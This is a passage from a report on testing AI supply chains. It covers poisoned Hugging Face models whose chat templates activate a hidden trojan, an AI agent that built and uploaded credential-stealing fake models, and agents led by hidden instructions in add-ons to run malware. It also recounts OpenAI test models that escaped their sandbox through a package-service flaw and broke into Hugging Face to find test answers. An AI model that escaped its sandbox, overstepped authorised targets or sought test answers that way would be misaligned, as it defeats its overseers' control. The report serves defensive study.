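Düzgün's title overstates the harm by calling the downloads "victims". The article itself explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Downloading a file also wasn't enough to infect anybody. Mir2k's users had to run the command that the model showed them, and timdedid's template needed an agent with permission to run commands. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far below 2,428. All five models were advertised as "uncensored", so a retailer looking for a customer-service chatbot would have been unlikely to choose one.

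### A test that came too early

Faisal dates Mir2k's uploads to 22 and 24 November. The account rewrote both templates on 26 November, the day of the scan. Until then, the files contained the trojan, but nothing prompted anyone to start it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that copies from before that date contain the trojan but not the rewritten template that activates it.

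Suppose the retailer's red team had downloaded the earlier model on 23 November and sent it 3,000 messages. Every reply would have looked normal, and by the rule of three the team could correctly have put that file's failure rate below about 0.1%. That estimate would not have applied to the model at the same address three days later, which had a template meant to put the attacker's command in every reply.

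Sending more messages on 23 November would not have revealed the bad behaviour, because it did not exist yet. With a rare trigger, the behaviour is already there and a tester might find it by chance, however unlikely that is. The statistics depend on the assumption that the model people use is the one the team tested, and Mir2k broke that assumption.

Keeping the tested copy would have protected the retailer, because a saved file does not receive a new template. But a company that never updates ends up with outdated components, as the video product did with FFmpeg. The better rule is to stay on a tested version until the next one has passed the same tests.

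Checking the file for extra data could also have found the trojan from the first day, 22 November, when a conversation with the model could not. In one of the two files the trojan was compressed, and Düzgün warns that antivirus engines do not detect the compressed version. A tool that only checks whether any data follows the parameters does not need to recognise that data.

The files would have passed a provenance check throughout, since they were exactly what Mir2k had published. Checksums became useful once people knew which files were malicious. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. But a file with the same checksum as one of timdedid's was still available from Ollama, another source of downloadable models, where its page showed 173 downloads. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove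 the copies that people already have.

ATLAS described this attack before it happened. MITRE had added Modify Prompt Construction Logic four months earlier, and the rug pull entry covers the delay before activation. Düzgün traces the template method to a demonstration by Pillar Security in July 2025 and to experiments by Fogel and colleagues on 18 models, but found no earlier public report that combined it with a hidden program activated by a later update. MITRE graded the template entry "Demonstrated" in July 2026, so a team that tested only "Realized" techniques would have skipped it.

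### Models that attack whoever loads them

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog into a different attacker on the same hub. On 24 November, two days before the scan, a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's open model. The repository contained code that stole passwords and keys from any computer that loaded the model with permission to run its publisher's code.

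JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the fake model. The agent ran its first test on its own machine, where the program stole the agent's keys and posted them online. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second fake that contained no parameters, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

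Of those 13 repositories, two were the fake models, nine were malformed files that the agent used to probe other software, and two were for receiving stolen data. The reported total therefore depends on whether it counts all malicious repositories or only fake models. JFrog's 2024 findings also depend on what is counted. It found roughly 100 uploads that did something hidden and unwanted on the user's computer, but told Ars Technica (2024) that ten were "truly malicious" and most of the others appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

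Hugging Face's own scanners missed all the models in the 2024 group. In March 2026, a fake model that gave an outsider remote control of the user's computer stayed online for three days and had 108 downloads, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). Each of the hub's scanners had either reported "No issue" or not yet finished. These cases show that the scanners have gaps, but not what share of malicious files they stop, because researchers write about the files that scanners miss, and files caught on arrival are rarely reported.

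Testing a model's answers does not protect against this kind of attack, because the harm occurs when the model is loaded, before anyone sends it a message. A red team that loaded the fake Llama on an ordinary work computer to test it could have been compromised. Useful precautions are to load unfamiliar models on an isolated machine, refuse to run a publisher's own code by default, and check who the publisher is. A day-old account offering a version of Meta's model should fail the publisher check. ATLAS has had an entry for tampered models since May 2021, so the main new element was who or what carried out the attack.

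### Weak points in the surrounding software

The PyTorch attack of December 2022 used a malicious package with the same name as a real one. A provenance check that tied each package to its official source would have stopped it. ATLAS had added its AI Software entry 19 months earlier.

The sabotage of Amazon's coding assistant in July 2025 fits the same entry, but a provenance check would not have helped customers, because Amazon distributed the altered extension. Running the extension might not have revealed the attack either, because the syntax error that protected users would also have hidden the attack from a tester. Amazon needed someone to review the change before releasing it.

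Some safeguards against malicious models have flaws. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Zafran found in diffusers, a Hugging Face software library with about seven million downloads a month. The library is supposed to load a publisher's own code only if the user has allowed it. But it checked for such code at one point and loaded it at another, so a malicious repository could pass the check and still run its code.

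One of the flaws depended on changing the repository between the check and the load, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests. Mir2k exploited the same weakness over several days. In both cases, the version that runs is not the version that passed inspection. Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026, Hugging Face released a corrected version on 1 May, and Zafran published its research in late July. Mascellino mentions no attacks that used the flaws, but a company that followed the standard advice to refuse custom code was less safe than it thought until it updated. Scanning models would not have exposed the problem unless someone had already uploaded a malicious one. Finding it required examining the library itself, which a white-box red team could have done.

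Attackers have also gone after the software that connects models to everything else. Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at three such systems and published its findings in August:

- LiteLLM is a gateway, which passes requests from a company's applications to the firms that supply its models. The attackers took keys and passwords, read the gateway's database and mined cryptocurrency.
- RAGFlow finds documents for a model to draw on. The attackers altered it so that it would send them any new model-provider key that an administrator entered.
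- Kestra runs automated workflows. The attackers used its normal ability to run tasks to search for secrets and, again, to mine cryptocurrency.

Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers got in through parts of this software exposed to the internet, though it could not tie the RAGFlow break-in to a particular flaw. Three investigations don't show how common such attacks are. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* provides some independent support. It covers the security company Wiz's work with honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do to them. Attackers tried to exploit LiteLLM there too, and to extract credentials from running AI systems.

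In Microsoft's three cases, the weak point was third-party software that attackers could reach from the internet, and no supplier had delivered anything malicious. An ordinary penetration test would have had a good chance of finding this weakness, and ATLAS and ATT&CK both list the exploitation of public-facing applications. AI makes the target more valuable because a gateway holds the keys to many services. Microsoft recommends giving each team its own key with a spending limit, which reduces the damage even if nobody notices the break-in.

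### OpenClaw and the search for chokepoints

The ATLAS catalogue covered attacks on the AI assistant OpenClaw less well. OpenClaw can act on a user's computer without asking for approval at each step, and its users install add-ons written by strangers. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation that matched reported OpenClaw incidents with ATLAS techniques and suggested mitigations. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* (2026) counts four cases and seven new techniques. A red team that worked through all of ATLAS a month earlier would have found no specific entries for those seven.

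MITRE also looked for the techniques attackers depend on most. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) explains that the investigators drew each attack as a flow of steps and used the drawings to deduce "chokepoint techniques", which are steps that many different attacks have to pass through. The retailer's refund function is a chokepoint, so the payment system's own check on refunds helps whichever route an attacker takes.

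This seems a better use of a catalogue than counting techniques, because it suggests where to defend first. But four cases are a small basis for deciding what attackers rely on, and one of them was the researcher's demonstration with the poisoned add-on rather than an attack. Steps that recur in a few weeks of early reports may partly reflect what researchers find easy to demonstrate.

SecurityWeek reports that the security company Acronis found attackers using ClawHub, a site for sharing OpenClaw add-ons, to spread malware. The attackers hid instructions in material that the agents read, which led the agents to download and run malicious code. One of the programs was well-known malware that steals data from Macs. Acronis also found two campaigns that abused Hugging Face repositories. It thinks criminals who used to spread malware through online advertisements are moving to sites that people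 trust.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face found an intruder in its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous system of AI agents had got in through a malicious dataset, which was able to run code because of flaws in the hub's automatic dataset processing. The agents then collected credentials and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend, reaching some internal datasets. At that point Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used.

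Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had reduced their safeguards to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through a package service developed by another company. They found a previously unknown flaw in the service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

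OpenAI's first statement named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. After a longer investigation, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the main driver was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that no human had directed the models' dangerous actions. So no criminal was involved, and the models were trying to get test answers, not targeting the hub's customers.

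Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. Its wording is stronger for the packages than for the models because a company can check a package against a trusted copy, whereas finding evidence of tampering depends on how much the logs recorded. If the retailer had recorded its base model's checksum before July, it could check in a few seconds whether that model had changed.

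The models got out of OpenAI's test environment through one outside component, the package service, and then into Hugging Face through another, a dataset. ATLAS fits the second step only loosely. Its older Data entry covers data that a victim trains on, not a dataset used to attack the hub storing it. The closer match, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, was added that same month. The security company Elastic describes the Hugging Face side as a "conventional intrusion path". ATT&CK has long covered most of what the agents did after getting in, such as stealing credentials and moving between servers.

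A red team might have found the flaw in the package service, which a version check would have missed because nobody knew about it. Hugging Face could have asked testers to upload datasets that imitated an attack without doing damage, and see how its processing system handled them. OpenAI could have tested whether the package service could be used to escape before giving capable models access to it. Provenance checks would not have helped, since the dataset did come from the account that uploaded it. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, caught the intrusion.

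In this incident, OpenAI could authorise attacks on its own test systems but not on Hugging Face. Human red-team testers are expected to stop at that boundary because they have agreed to it. An AI tester may try to get past it to finish its task, so red teams that use AI also need to enforce the rules of engagement technically. OpenAI is building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access further.

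### Which checks would have worked

The table gives the closest ATLAS entry for each case and the check most likely to have caught the problem. These are judgements made with hindsight, not findings by MITRE or the companies.

| Case | What failed | Closest ATLAS entry | Listed beforehand? | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k's models, 2026 | Model file and its template | Modify Prompt Construction Logic; AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | Yes | A file check from the first day; a test conversation only after the update |
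| timdedid's models, 2026 | Template | Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Yes | A file check; a test of an agent with its tools connected |
| The AI agent's fake models, 2026 | Code supplied with the model | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Yes | A check on the publisher; loading in isolation |
| PyTorch, 2022 | Choice between two packages with one name | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Yes | A provenance check |
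| Amazon's coding assistant, 2025 | Amazon's release process | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Yes | Review of the change before release |
| diffusers, 2026 | The library's own safeguard | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Yes | A white-box red team |
| AI gateways and similar software, 2026 | Software exposed to the internet | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Yes | A penetration test |
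| OpenClaw, 2026 | An agent with wide powers, and its add-ons | Seven new techniques | No | A red team that tested the whole agent |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Package service and dataset processing | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, loosely | Added the same month | A red team that tested both systems |

In seven of the nine cases, the catalogue already had a suitable entry, sometimes for years, so missing entries explain few of these failures. More often, nobody had applied a known idea to the component, or somebody had applied it once and the component then changed.

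Sending messages to a model, as contestants did in the big competitions, would have exposed only the poisoned templates, and Mir2k's only after the update. Finding most of the other failures required checking a file, a publisher, a library or a server. Judging by these cases, a retailer with a small budget would do better to spend the first few days on such checks, and set them to rerun at every update, before paying anyone to test the chatbot with messages.

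The checks in the right-hand column would have been harder to choose before the attacks became public. The cases also favour attacks that leave traces, such as a strange file, a stolen key or heavy processor use. None of the nine involves a backdoor in a model's parameters, which would leave none of these traces.

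## How much of the known threats red teams cover

Most of the attacks on public supply chains used techniques that ATLAS already listed, so a red team working from the catalogue could have known to test for them. It is hard to tell how often red teams do this because companies rarely publish their test plans. The evidence comes from surveys in which people describe their organisations' practices, and from documents that compare a set of tests or a whole framework with a list of threats.

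### Surveys before the chatbots

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. At each one they spoke to a machine-learning developer and someone responsible for security, who in small organisations could be the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

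All but two of the organisations built their systems with outside frameworks or rented machine-learning services. Yet when the interviewers asked which attack would hurt them most, nobody chose an attack on the supply chain or on software dependencies. This probably understates their concern about suppliers, because the interviewers listed data poisoning and backdoored models separately, and both can arrive through a supplier. Ten chose data poisoning and four chose backdoored models.

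The interviews also suggest why few organisations would have tested outside components. Many security analysts assumed the large companies behind popular frameworks had already tested them against such attacks. One respondent rented machine learning as a service and expected the provider to make it robust. Siva Kumar and colleagues called for a shared catalogue of attacks, and Microsoft and MITRE released the forerunner of ATLAS later that year.

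Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Twenty-four (17%) said that somebody had got around their AI system. Based on the descriptions, the researchers counted only five of these reports as attacks on machine learning, and two of those concerned self-driving cars whose errors may have been accidental. Of the other 19 reports, nine were too vague to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency.

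One of the five closely resembles the risk from the retailer's data vendor. Employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. A labelling contractor already has access to the training data, but the most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given in 14 replies, was that nobody outside the organisation could reach it.

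Grosse and colleagues also included an invented attack in their questionnaire, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. This is a reason for some caution about surveys that ask people to rate threats from a list.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people in much the same position as the retailer's engineers. They interviewed 16 developers who build software around pre-trained models and surveyed another 86. The developers generally knew what could go wrong but often did too little about it while preparing a project and choosing a model. They blamed poor documentation and a lack of concrete guidance, among other things.

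The study covers failures of all kinds, including false answers and privacy leaks, so it is only indirect evidence about red teaming. Still, a provenance check or file scan would be easiest at the stage the study identifies as weak. Actual practice may be worse than the study suggests, because the researchers interviewed 13 of the 667 Hugging Face users they contacted, and people who volunteer an hour to discuss AI failures probably think about them more than most.

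The engineers who choose models may also be the least worried about attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that concern about attacks on AI was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The survey covered only 12 professionals, so this is weak evidence.

The most encouraging figure is from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which found that 64% of surveyed organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. The survey covered 804 executives, academics and leaders from civil society and the public sector in 92 countries, according to AB Magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. An assessment could range from a red-team exercise to a form that the vendor fills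 in, so 64% is closer to an upper limit on the share of organisations that red-team than an estimate of it. The figure also includes the 24% of organisations that assess a tool only once. They would have approved the fake Postmark tool before its harmful update and not reassessed it afterwards.

*Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (THE Journal, 2026) gives a much lower figure, reporting that only 6% of education organisations had done any AI red teaming. The data-security company Kiteworks surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders across ten industries. If they were spread evenly, 22 or 23 would work in education, and 6% of those would be one or two people. The headline also gives the figure as 6% of "student-facing systems", which is a different measure. A university that had tested one of its 20 systems would count fully towards the share of organisations but add very little to the share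 of systems.

Some organisations cannot test everything because they don't know what they have. In a February 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey reported by Business Wire, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their AI agents. A list updated every few months might be enough to plan a test, so the share that could plan one is probably higher.

None of these figures measures the share of organisations that red-team components from their suppliers. The World Economic Forum's figure is the closest, since many of the AI tools that companies assess come from outside the company. But an organisation can assess a finished tool without examining the models, packages and data inside it.

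Interviews with red teamers provide more evidence about obstacles to their work than about how much it covers. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, more than half of whom had under a year's experience. The researchers concluded that organisational resistance and inertia made the work less effective, and recommended red teaming throughout development. Because they were studying harm to users, they excluded two people who tested AI in textile factories. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the study provides little evidence about suppliers.

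For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers interviewed 22 practitioners and based their questions on datasets and articles the interviewees had published, to stop them from describing an idealised version of their work. A survey of supply-chain testing could guard against this by asking each organisation which outside component it tested last and what the test involved.

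### The charge of "security theater"

In January 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* applied the term "security theatre" to AI red teaming. The term means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Governments had by then begun to rely on red teaming. A US presidential order mentioned it eight times but did not specify which risks it should cover, who should take part or what should happen to the results.

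Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, and found no agreement on what red teaming should involve. Five exercises tested models or chatbots from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the sixth was the public event at DEF CON. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to look for harms that were easy to provoke, so harder ones may have gone untested. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were public for only three of the six exercises. All six found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

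The research papers had a similar bias. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaking private information. Feffer and colleagues cite six papers on poisoning the data used to tune or run a model, so attacks through suppliers were at most a small part of what researchers called red teaming.

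They saw some value in red teaming, which in every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they objected that officials and companies used this vague term to answer every worry about safety. They relied only on public information.

Bullwinkel and colleagues later answered part of this criticism. They acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and responded with Microsoft's experience. Their five headings for describing a finding address the complaint that exercises often lack a clear threat model. Six months later, Majumdar and colleagues still worried that red teaming could be more of a performance than a way to reduce risk, and that teams tested models while neglecting the systems around them.

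In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2024 review, reported that none of the 99 papers on AI red teams they examined described a pre-engagement stage, in which a team and its client agree on the scope and rules. The guides from OWASP and the Japan AI Safety Institute do cover this stage.

Disclosure has improved less. Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for every exercise, including what resources it used, who would fix the problems and how anyone would check the fixes. They also wanted reports to name significant risks the team had knowingly left untested. But Microsoft's published case studies still don't show which supply-chain threats its team tried. The charge of theatre still applies to a company that announces a red-team exercise without saying what it covered, though it was too broad for red teaming as a whole.

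### Making and reading a coverage map

A coverage map is a catalogue of threats with each entry marked to show whether it was tested. To make one from ATLAS, a team chooses a version, lists its techniques under their tactics, and marks each technique as tested, partly tested, untested or out of scope. People also call the map a heatmap because many teams colour the boxes. The coverage percentage depends heavily on what the team counts. For example, a hypothetical team might have a list of 84 techniques, of which it tests 40 fully and 20 partly, and declares 24 out of scope. Its coverage is about 48% if it counts only the fully tested techniques against the whole list, but 100% if it also counts the partly tested ones and excludes those out of scope.

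| What the team counts | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests, out of all techniques | 40 ÷ 84 | 48% |
| Full tests, out of techniques in scope | 40 ÷ 60 | 67% |
| Full and partial tests, out of all techniques | 60 ÷ 84 | 71% |
| Full and partial tests, out of techniques in scope | 60 ÷ 60 | 100% |

A team could honestly report any of these figures if it explained the rule behind it, because a buyer can't distinguish the 48% from the 100% without knowing that rule.

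Gray Swan, which runs large agent competitions, published its *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* on 13 February 2026 to show what its own products cover. The company claims direct coverage of 13 of ATLAS's 14 tactics (93%) and of 83% of "key techniques". It also claims to cover 6 of the 14 techniques for AI agents that ATLAS added in October 2025 (43%).

The figure for tactics is the least informative, because a product can address a tactic without covering most of its techniques. The 83% applies only to a selection of "key" techniques, and a vendor making that selection has an incentive to choose those it covers. The 43% is probably the most useful of the three for a company like the retailer, whose chatbot calls outside tools.

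Gray Swan defines direct coverage as automated and ready for production, and partial coverage as detection or services. It openly puts traditional security and infrastructure out of scope, which is fair for a company that specialises in attacks on models and agents. But the open container registries, the PyTorch package and the exposed AI gateways were all failures of ordinary software or infrastructure. A retailer that bought Gray Swan's products would still need someone else to test for such failures.

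The map is also a vendor's description of its products, not a record of tests on a customer's system. Gray Swan sells filters and monitoring as well as red teaming, so it may list a technique as covered because a product defends against it, even if testers don't try it. The retailer would need a second map showing what the testers did to its own chatbot.

### The arithmetic of a growing list

Gray Swan's map uses a version of ATLAS with 66 techniques, but ATLAS already had 84 by November 2025, three months before the map came out. A coverage percentage can therefore be out of date when a company publishes it.

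For example, a team that had tested 60 of the 66 techniques listed in September 2025 could have reported 91% coverage. The same work would have covered only 71% of the 84 techniques listed that November and, if MITRE had kept all 60, 59% of the 101 in the July 2026 release. Coverage would have fallen because there were more known attacks that the team had not tried.

The fall is useful if the team reports it properly. A manager who saw only the two percentages might think the testers had become careless, and a team could avoid the question by keeping the old list. It would be better to give the catalogue's version and date with every score, and to list separately the techniques MITRE has added since the last test.

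Testing techniques one at a time also leaves out attacks that combine them, such as the Postmark theft. A team that tests all 84 techniques individually has covered 100% of the list, but it has tested none of the 84 × 83 × 82 = 571,704 possible sequences of three different techniques.

Most of these sequences make no sense as attacks, because an attacker can't usually steal data from a system before breaking into it. Even if only 1% were plausible, more than 5,700 would remain, far too many to test by hand. The team also can't infer the results from its separate tests. The retailer's chatbot might safely handle a tampered tracking reply when it has no refund function, and its refund function might work correctly with genuine replies, but a tampered reply could still trigger an improper refund when the two are combined. The team has to use its diagram of the system to pick the few sequences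 that would do serious harm.

### Scoring the frameworks themselves

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, tried to measure what the frameworks themselves leave out in systems where several AI agents share tools and memory. They wrote a long technical description of such systems and had generative AI propose threats to each part. A certified specialist in AI agents reviewed the resulting candidates, about 1,700 in all. The researchers organised the results into 193 main threats in nine categories, then scored 16 frameworks, including ATLAS, against every threat on a three-point scale. They expected a framework to average at least 2.

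OWASP's agent-security project scored highest overall, at 65.3%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office, the CDAO, scored highest for the development and operation of a system. The frameworks' average score was lowest for non-determinism, the tendency of agents to act differently when given the same task (1.231), and second lowest for data leakage (1.340). Five threats were not covered by any framework.

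OWASP's top score of 65.3% is probably its average rating on a scale from 1 to 3, divided by 3. It can't be the share of all threats covered, because Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covered a majority of the threats in any single category. If the score was calculated this way, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%, and OWASP's average rating would be 1.96, just under halfway between the lowest and highest possible ratings.

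The method also made low scores more likely. The researchers told the AI to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, including in NIST's publications. This removed much of what the existing frameworks cover well. Some of the 193 threats also overlap. At least two describe tools that run unseen when a user accepts a suggestion. Nguyen and colleagues' list gives red teams useful ideas, including the approval fatigue that Microsoft's testers exploited, but the percentages are a poor guide to how well a framework covers the retailer's single chatbot.

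Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) made a simpler comparison in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, rating frameworks "yes", "partial" or "no" in seven areas. ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists all received "partial" for supply chains. ATLAS received "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, which seems too harsh for a December 2025 report, since Gray Swan counts 14 agent techniques added to ATLAS that October. Cisco's own framework received "yes" in all seven areas, as would be expected when a company rates frameworks on the areas it considered important when designing its own.

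### What a high score leaves out

Coverage scores usually don't measure how thoroughly a team tested each technique. A team that tries a technique once and a team that tries it 500 times can both mark it as tested.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has studied a similar problem in detecting attacks on ordinary computer networks. Security teams often match their detection rules to ATT&CK techniques and treat every matched technique as covered. The Center examined 144 rules for Windows security logs and found that this matching alone did not show the depth or quality of detection. A second case study, on the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, showed that high technique coverage can hide gaps.

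The Center also proposes measuring implementation coverage and detection quality. Implementation coverage measures how many of the different ways of carrying out a technique the rules would catch. Detection quality measures whether the rules are precise and still work when an attacker changes methods. The Center developed these measures for detection, so a red team would have to adapt them, but implementation coverage is easy to adapt. In the sample record, for example, the retailer's team tested only one of the three forms of AI Agent Tool Poisoning, but an ordinary map would mark the whole technique as tested.

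Sinha and colleagues make a compatible suggestion for AI weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix. They would treat each weakness as a class and record every specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. A report would then be less likely to present one blocked prompt injection as protection against prompt injection in general.

Attacks that are not in the catalogue don't affect the score. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats to machine learning. Only 26 came from incidents in ATLAS. Another 12 came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and 55 came from research papers. The paper reports several threats that ATLAS did not cover, such as backdoors in image generators and poisoning of models that several organisations train together.

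ATLAS does not necessarily miss 67 of the 93 threats, because a threat that appears in a research paper can also fit a general ATLAS technique, as a backdoored image generator fits Poison AI Model. The researchers used a language model to extract attack techniques from more than 300 articles, and it may have split one technique into several. Even so, a team that wants to find uncatalogued attacks could start with recent papers and incident reports on the kinds of component it uses. Foundjem and colleagues also found that certain machine-learning libraries and model hubs had dense clusters of vulnerabilities and lacked effective systems for tracking problems and passing on fixes. An ATLAS score would not show whether the retailer depended on one of those libraries.

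Red teams also leave some threats untested because suppliers refuse them access. Feffer and colleagues found that even expert teams most often had only an interface for sending requests to a model. The retailer's testers might examine every conversation from the data vendor and mark data poisoning as tested, although the developer of the base model had never let them see its training data. A single mark for the whole system would hide the fact that the base model's data was never examined. A better map would have a row for each technique and a column for each component, so that the vendor's data and the base model's data received separate marks.

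Such a map should also distinguish "refused" from "out of scope". Servers that the retailer leaves out of its own test are out of scope, a choice that reflects the retailer's priorities. If the courier refuses to answer questions about how it secures its tool, the retailer has learned something about the courier and may want to limit what the tool can do.

Missing cost data is the hardest gap to fill, because so few organisations publish it. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed had a published full cost. Companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdsourced testers, but not what they spent on experts or automated testing, so outsiders can't tell how much coverage a given budget should buy or whether a small company could afford to repeat the work.

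The techniques a team leaves out are also likely to be the harder ones, because testers with little time choose what is easy. In supply-chain work, that means checking version numbers and sending messages to a chatbot. Inspecting processors or searching a model for a backdoor takes far more time and skill. If a team offers the retailer 90% coverage, the retailer should ask for an estimate of what the other 10% would cost, since it may contain most of the work.
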